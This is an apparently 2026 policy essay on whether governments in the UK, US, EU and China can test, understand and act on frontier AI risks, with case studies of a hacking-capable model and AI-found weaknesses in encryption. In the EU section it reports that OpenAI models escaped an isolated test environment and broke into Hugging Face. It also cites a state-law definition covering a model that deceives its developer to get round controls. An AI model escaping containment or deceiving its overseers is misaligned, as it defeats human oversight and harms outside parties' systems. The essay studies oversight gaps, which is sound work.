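A government cannot learn anything from a developer's test results unless it employs people who can interpret them. If those experts recognise a danger, ministers also need the legal power to act on it. Otherwise, they can only ask the developer to wait.

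Suppose a government's response succeeds only if all six abilities work, and each works 80% of the time, independently of the others. The response would then succeed 0.8^6, or 26%, of the time. Making one ability perfect would raise that only to 33%. A government with five abilities at 95% and one at 10% averages 81%, but its responses would succeed about 8% of the time.

Real governments have more leeway than this. A company may cooperate even when the law doesn't require it to, and a law can force it to hand over information that officials lack. But a government that is very good at testing models may still lack the power to stop one.

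The ratings below are rough judgments for December 2026. China's are the least certain, because outsiders see less of how its regulators work.

| Ability | UK | US | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Good, but voluntary | Good, but mostly voluntary | Strong after release, disputed before | Strong for public services |
| Understanding it | Strong | Strong in places | Growing | Unclear |
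| Legal authority | Weak | Patchy | Strong after release | Strong |
| Acting in time | Untested | Fast on security, slow otherwise | Slow | Fast |
| Enforcing | Weak | Patchy | Strong on paper | Strong at home |
| Coordinating | Fair | Weak | Fair | Weak |

### Britain's testers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. It grew out of a taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million, and in 2025 it had about £66 million a year. It also funds outside researchers, and says it has given them more than £15 million so far. An opinion article in the European Business Review put its staff at over 150 in early 2025, when the EU AI Office had about 85.

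Governments need money for testing because good tests are expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's July warning that cheaper evaluations could lead policymakers to underestimate models. A government that cuts spending on tests may therefore get falsely reassuring results.

AISI has no statutory powers. It cannot demand access to a model, fine a company for refusing, or delay a release, and Britain still has no bill that would change this. Companies still have reasons to cooperate. They get free testing by people who know about secret threats, and they may hope that cooperating will prevent a stricter law. These reasons are weakest when a company is in a hurry or expects a bad result, which is when the government most needs access.

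AISI has no powers of its own, so its influence depends on who listens to it. It can still mitigate risks without a statute, because its findings, including those on Anthropic's Mythos model, can prompt British banks and hospitals to strengthen their defences and persuade developers to fix safeguards.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It opened as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and renamed it again in 2026. Its official tasks, according to the Commerce Department, include evaluating models with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"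 by foreign governments.

Testing is voluntary here too. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI in 2024. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The centre therefore has access to most of the leading developers, which is more than the EU had at the time.

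The centre has had little money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, about an eighth of AISI's later budget. In NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the administration asked for $831.9 million for the whole agency, a cut of about $628 million, or 43%. Congress sets the final figure and often ignores such requests, but an agency facing a cut of that size will find it hard to recruit engineers whom AI companies also want. A draft bill that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June would write the centre's duties into law and let the commerce secretary study whether to make it a separate agency.

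CAISI's findings may not reach others who could use them. In late June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its test findings. The executive order of 2 June had just given important roles in AI security to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. The framework for reviewing frontier models under that order is confidential, and in September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked the president to publish it.

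Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But members of Congress, state governments and hospitals cannot act on findings they never see. Keeping the framework itself secret is harder to justify, because rules about who tests a model, and when, are of little use to a hacker.

The United States has acted faster than Europe. US directives reportedly led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and no European government has done anything comparable.

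### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Later accounts list SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's testing in May, is not among the six.

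The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December, at a meeting with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

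| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that checks the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim rather than a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

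The companies will have had about three months from signing to hire an auditor, much less than the 22 months New York's RAISE Act will take from introduction to application. An auditor inside the company may also see things that a government tester with access to a finished model would not, such as how the developer runs its internal tests.

The pledges are voluntary, however, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies choose and pay the auditors. They also write the standards they have promised to meet by the end of January, so a company could keep every promise and still have weak controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

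For now, the accord improves the government's information more than its authority, and this is deliberate. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules. If it does, officials could base the rules on the auditors' first reports.

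### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

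Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the EU's AI Office cannot restrict a model from the European market and can only impose fines. *Article 93* of the AI Act does allow the European Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a company that ignores the request faces a fine, so Scannell is broadly right about the final sanction. A recall would also do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

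The European Commission's AI Office has a very small staff for the powers it holds. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that it employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. The two units that deal with compliance and with the risks of advanced models have 71 people in total, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts during 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, 2026).

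Filling all those posts would bring the total to about 111. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. By early September the office had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. Even if all 71 of its people worked only on those requests, there would be just over two per company.

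The EU AI Office has been slow to hire, especially for senior posts. Applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. More than a year and a half later, around the time enforcement began, the European Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

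To fill part of the gap, the Commission announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve for two years, advise on how to evaluate models and can alert the office to systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. One member is Markus Anderljung, whose paper described the unexpected capabilities problem. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). However, most members have jobs at universities, so they cannot replace full-time investigators.

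The detailed rules on how the office gets access to a model and conducts a case that may lead to a fine took effect on 10 August, eight days after its enforcement powers. They give a company the right to see the file and reply to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These rights protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they also mean that a case will probably take months, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

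### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 exposed a more basic limit. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. At least one of the models was unreleased.

The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Exempting earlier work makes sense if a model cannot hurt anybody until its developer releases it, and it spares researchers paperwork on experiments that may come to nothing. The drafters did not foresee that a test meant to stay in the laboratory could reach another company's computers.

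Lawyers disagree about what the clause means in that case. Scannell thinks the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a developer has put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official took a middle position, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the law becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Both views come from a Euronews article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

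The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. That reading would solve most of the problem, but it would leave very little of the exemption, since developers use nearly all their models internally. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, asked the Commission to clarify its interpretation and said the Act needs updating if the exemption covers escapes.

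If a court eventually accepts Scannell's reading, a company could decline to answer questions about its tests. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the office found them insufficient. It then sent formal requests that covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the first test of how the rules are enforced. By mid-October, the office had not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

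Reporting duties have a similar gap. The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident known as RubyGems.

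American state laws might not have done better. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law define a reportable incident in the same four ways. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met all those conditions. A company would often have to investigate an incident thoroughly just to learn whether the law required a report.

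A law that applies only after a model is released leaves the government uninformed during testing, when testers start to find the unknown abilities in step (1). It also does not cover a company's internal use of its most capable models.

### China's filing system

China requires companies to get approval before releasing some generative AI services. Under its 2023 measures, a company whose public service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

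China's regulator knows who offers which service, and it can order a company to stop. China was also quick to make companies report what goes wrong. In July 2025, it and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

But most of the 31 risks concern what a model says, such as content that undermines the state or discriminates against a group. A model could get a perfect score and still be very good at breaking into computers. The measures also leave out companies that build or use a model without offering it to the public, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face would raise much the same question about the measures as about the AI Act. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, and the regulator has no control over copies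 that people run abroad.

### Working across borders

None of the four governments can manage frontier AI alone, although the United States comes closest. Britain and the EU depend on American companies for access to nearly all the leading models. When Mythos alarmed European officials in the spring, the AI Office could not yet compel access to the model, and Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

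Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn from a report that an American company sent to Brussels, even though no federal law requires the company to send it to Washington. AISI already shares its findings with allied governments.

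Politics is the bigger obstacle. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says the US delegation to the February summit promoted "the rejection of global governance" in favour of each country's sovereignty over AI. That position leaves room for agreements between two governments, such as joint testing, but makes a rule binding developers in every country unlikely for now. Without such a rule, a developer under pressure in one country can point to rivals in another.

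### Agencies that do not specialise in AI

Most harm from AI will reach people through banks, hospitals, schools and employers, which other agencies supervise. A 2026 survey of 130 central banks and financial authorities suggests that many of those agencies are not yet monitoring its use. Only 24% collected data on how widely their industry had adopted AI, and another 43% had no plans to start within two years. At the pace METR most recently estimated, the length of tasks that models can complete would double six times in those two years.

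A financial supervisor can do a lot without such data. It can inspect a bank's lending model or punish a bank that loses customers' money, whatever software the bank used. But it will struggle to notice a danger that doesn't show up in any single bank's records. For example, if most of a country's banks rely on the same two or three AI models, one flaw could affect them all on the same day.

Financial supervisors are also among the better-equipped regulators, since they can usually charge fees to the industry and employ many people who are good with numbers. If three-quarters of them lack this basic information, agencies with less money are unlikely to be ahead.

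### Whether governments are better placed than they look

Most of the resources a government can use to deal with AI lie outside AISI, CAISI and the AI Office, especially in its security agencies. The NSA employs thousands of specialists in computer intrusion, and its staff know about real attacks that no AI company has seen. In May the US military announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their models on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Officials with this access can learn a good deal about what the models can do.

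This is a strong reply about governments' ability to understand AI risks, at least for the United States and a few of its allies. It is weaker for other countries, most of which have nothing like the NSA, and for other abilities. Intelligence agencies keep what they know secret, and their job includes using new hacking techniques as well as defending against them. They also have no authority to order a domestic company to change its product.

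Existing regulators can provide some of the authority governments need. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny. These demands work much like subpoenas, so the FTC can already compel information that CAISI can only request. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive the public, which could give the accord some legal force if a company announced safeguards it did not have. But the FTC has to connect each case to consumer protection, and a company whose model helps someone build a weapon may not have deceived any consumer.

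Governments also have broader emergency powers. In 2023 President Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report their largest training runs to the government. The act remained in force after the order ended. British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 without waiting for Parliament, although the regulations lapse after 30 days. They can do this only if a serious emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. That condition is much easier to meet after hospitals have lost their computers than on the basis of an evaluation suggesting that a model is dangerous, so these powers help more with limiting harm than with preventing it.

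The most optimistic reply is that AI could make governments faster. Models can already read thousands of pages of company documents, compare a safety plan with later incident reports, and look for flaws in government software. An AI Office of 71 people with good tools might do the work of a much larger one. If the tools improved as quickly as the models being supervised, the gap between governments and companies would stop growing.

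In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the US federal government adopts AI much more slowly than companies do. The causes include slow procurement, old computer systems and difficulty in hiring technical staff, and better AI models don't remove any of them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, returned to procurement and expertise in April 2026.

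Vaintrob wrote before the military's agreements of May 2026, which show that one part of the government can buy AI quickly when its leaders want to. But the military still has to learn to use the tools well, and it has more money and more freedom in what it buys than a consumer regulator has. Security agencies will probably have capable AI, while the offices that supervise banks, medicines or AI developers have little. Vaintrob also warns that governments that delay adopting AI may have to rush it during a crisis, with little time to check whether the tools are reliable.

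Better tools would mostly help officials understand more and work faster. They would not give AISI the power to demand a model, settle what the AI Act's exemption means or persuade Washington to accept an international rule. The tools would also come from the companies that officials are supposed to supervise. A regulator that used OpenAI's model to review OpenAI's safety reports would need an independent way to check the answers, which would require the same scarce experts.

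## Two tests in 2026: cyberattack and cryptography

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that was far better than its predecessors at breaking into computers. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Governments learned about both dangers from the developers. The two cases test all the factual steps of Clifford's argument at once, because officials had to respond to abilities that already existed and that almost nobody outside the companies could examine.

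### What Anthropic knew about Mythos

Anthropic says it did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Its technical post called the model's hacking ability "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted in *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). The model found years-old flaws in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD, according to a summary of the same post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026).

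An ability can be predictable even if nobody trained a model for it. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding code, which developers train models to do. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, adds that hacking suits AI unusually well because each stage of an attack produces logs and error messages that the model can use to check whether that stage worked.

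Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, gives a partial chronology. During training, the model showed signs that it would be very capable in general. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February. Tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

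The company could therefore tell during training that a stronger model was coming, but it needed tests to learn how well the model could hack. This fits the narrow version of step (1), in which people can foresee the general direction but not particular abilities.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It called this programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic said that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model.

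### What AISI found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the AI Security Institute on 13 April, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

AISI had also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

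Ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate, because three successes are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more useful, and it also showed progress earlier. Opus 4.6, released in February, got halfway through the simulation on average but never finished it, so counting only complete attacks would have given it a score of zero.

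The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no staff defending it and lacked common security software. AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, and it gave the model access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In 2023, Clifford told the committee it was an open question whether anyone could use a model to carry out a large cyberattack. AISI's results show that a model can carry out a small attack, but they do not settle Clifford's question.

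The test may also have understated the model's capabilities, because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Many attackers could afford to go past that limit. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that an attack using 100 million tokens would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview.

AISI tested the model again in May, and the model finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. It had failed to complete Cooling Tower in April.

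The model had probably changed between the two tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April, and attributes the Cooling Tower result to the stronger version. If AISI's April results came from the early version, the British government's first public assessment described a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were already using.

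### Whether the leap was real

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. A few weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks. Mythos Preview scored 68.6% in that comparison, a little below AISI's original figure. No disaster followed GPT-5.5's release.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were also unimpressed. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. They had already checked the code with several other AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that this one was better at finding problems.

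Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two skills that people had mixed up in the argument. An attacker needs both to find a flaw and to write an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner has forbidden.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers used the early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

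The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people may have found more flaws because they were searching much harder. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious.

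Newer tests support Anthropic's claim about exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on 41 old flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run code of its choosing. No other model with the same tools did this with any of the flaws. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models, but the academics who designed the test checked the results.

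They also acknowledge that when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure it. A government without its own difficult tests, such as AISI's, therefore had to rely on the company's account of how much the model had improved.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

AISI described Mythos Preview as a step up "in a landscape where cyber performance was already rapidly improving". In a year, the best models had gone from completing no expert tasks to completing nearly three-quarters of them. Anyone who followed those results would have expected AI hacking to become a serious problem soon.

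They would probably still have got the date wrong. A model with Mythos Preview's skill at exploits was due around November 2026, according to Epoch AI's trend. Forecasting was even harder than this implies, because some of the tests in the index did not exist in April.

Seven months is a small error compared with that of the biosecurity experts, who predicted that one threshold would be crossed about five years later than it was, but it is about as long as California's legislature took to pass SB 1047. A law timed to take effect in November would not have been in force when the model arrived.

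### How governments responded

Officials began to respond within days. The table includes the measures that Aldasoro and colleagues list, along with actions by the White House and AISI.

| Date in 2026 | Days after announcement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | 6 | AISI publishes its first results |
| 15 April | 8 | The UK government publishes an open letter about the cyber threat from AI; Reuters reports that the European Central Bank will question banks about the model |
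| 19 May | 42 | G7 finance ministers and central bankers promise to share more information and map the cyber risks of AI |
| 2 June | 56 | President Trump signs an executive order on frontier AI and national security |
| 12 June | 66 | Anthropic suspends two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because of US directives |
| 22 June | 76 | Cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urge organisations to repair flaws faster |
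| 25 June | 79 | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 |

The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve also met the heads of large banks in April. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the main economies, received a briefing.

Most of the early responses were warnings or requests for information. These could still help, because a bank that hears about a threat in April can start repairing its systems without waiting for a law. AISI told organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs, advice that applies whichever model an attacker uses.

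Anthropic, rather than any of these governments, decided who could use Mythos Preview. CISA, the US agency that helps to protect civilian networks, reportedly had no access in the spring, and European authorities had to ask for it. Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic later expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Even the NSA's red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, had reportedly lost access by late June because their authority to use the model came through Anthropic's programme.

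The White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the company was planning a limited launch.

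Officials therefore influenced another company's release 79 days after Anthropic's announcement, while the House bill that two members drafted on the day of the announcement is still not law. But GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks, had come out about two months before the government's request to OpenAI, so the request was too late for that level of skill. It also worked only because OpenAI agreed to it.

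### The weaknesses in encryption

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key. This is safe only as long as nobody can solve certain mathematical problems quickly. RSA, a common method, depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers. A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a few lines of code, but if somebody finds a fast way to solve one of these problems, everyone who relies on it may have to switch to a different method.

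Many organisations had already started to change their cryptography because quantum computers could one day solve the mathematical problems that today's main methods rely on. In 2024 NIST published standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which is based on different mathematics.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current cryptography. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and said that they did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

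The statement does not name the affected methods. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks and the official warnings. The NSA's guidance did not say that either method was broken. It even suggested longer RSA keys as a stopgap, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

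*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that their models were advancing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

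On 9 September, Pimpale (2026) warned publicly of the general danger in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, saying that AI might break public-key encryption by improving the mathematics. The private talks had already begun by then, so the companies and the NSA were ahead of any reader who took the article as an early warning.

The official warning caused much confusion. On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. The same day, it and two other agencies jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, because replacing encryption takes years and has to start well before an attack is possible. But Anthropic had just published a separate, theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards, and many people thought the NSA was referring to that. Cryptocurrencies,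 which depend on encryption, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts how even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

Officials and companies had a reason to be vague, since anyone who learns which method is weak knows where to look for an attack. The companies withheld their techniques and even the exact dates of their discoveries.

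### The reported request to pause

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency had reportedly made the request weeks earlier. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

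The joint statement does not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

In a Fortune article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues against slowing the research. She accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a dangerous discovery. But people trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep a mathematical discovery to themselves, so a pause would not stop an adversary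 from making the same one. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although her argument does not depend on it.

Intelligence officials were worried about independent discovery, and VandeHei reports that some also feared China could steal the companies' work. Goldwasser's argument is weaker against the fear of theft, because a spy can steal an attack only after someone has developed it.

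The case for a pause depends on how far behind other researchers are. If a foreign laboratory is three months from the same result, a pause gains three months at most, and defenders lose the chance to learn how serious the weakness is. If the nearest rival is two years behind, a pause could gain much more, but only if organisations use the time to replace their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a capable rival would not take long to find them too.

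### How much time the warnings gave

Warning time is the time between the first good evidence of a dangerous ability and the first serious harm from it. After the Mythos announcement, defenders had a few weeks before GPT-5.5, which showed similar skill on some tests, became available to more people. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 18 days later, though with safeguards to limit its use for hacking.

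Software makers responded quickly. Firefox's monthly count of security repairs rose sixfold after the announcement, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. But a repair helps only the people who install it, and the number of critical flaws reported worldwide had risen from about 10 a day to almost 20. A hospital with old computers and two technicians could fall further behind on repairs, and how quickly it installs them matters more to its security than how quickly a law passes.

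Encryption needs a longer warning. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for deciding when to start replacing it. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption and *z* the years until somebody can break it. There is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

The secrecy period matters because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it later. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Nobody can recover the copies attackers have already made. If a hospital finishes replacing its encryption in 2030 and its records must stay secret for 20 years, the old encryption has to stay unbroken until 2050.

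Organisations have very different timetables for the change:

| Organisation | Planned completion |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| US agencies, most important systems | 2030 for exchanging keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
| UK organisations, highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US agencies, everything else | 2035 |

The US dates come from Matishak and Martin's account of an executive order signed in June. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the same order as moving the whole federal deadline to 2030. A 2030 deadline would fall about three years after the two companies that reported the weaknesses expect to finish. If the 2035 date is right, the gap is about eight years. The companies have fewer old systems to replace, but they know exactly what they found, and they moved up their own deadline,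 which had been several years away.

Governments would be in a worse position if they had not been preparing for quantum computers. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Officials started that work without knowing that AI would find weaknesses in the older methods.

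### What governments would have known without the companies

Both warnings depended on a developer testing for a dangerous ability, finding it and telling somebody. The companies had good reasons to do so, because their own systems use the same encryption and Anthropic would have faced severe criticism if criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals. A company short of money or racing a rival might have chosen differently, and governments might then have found out only after an attack.

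Anthropic and OpenAI say that they reported the encryption weaknesses "promptly", but they are not publishing exactly when they found them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a two-week delay from a three-month one.

Britain's cyber agency learned of the encryption discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. Countries with less close ties to Washington may have had to wait for the public warning.

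The US government may be better equipped than its voluntary testing agreements suggest, at least against threats to national security. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public realises, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. But VandeHei does not name the models or explain what was wrong with them, so Congress and the public cannot tell whether the government stopped the right ones, or whether the NSA learned about their problems from its own tests or from the companies.

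## Too early to know, too late to change

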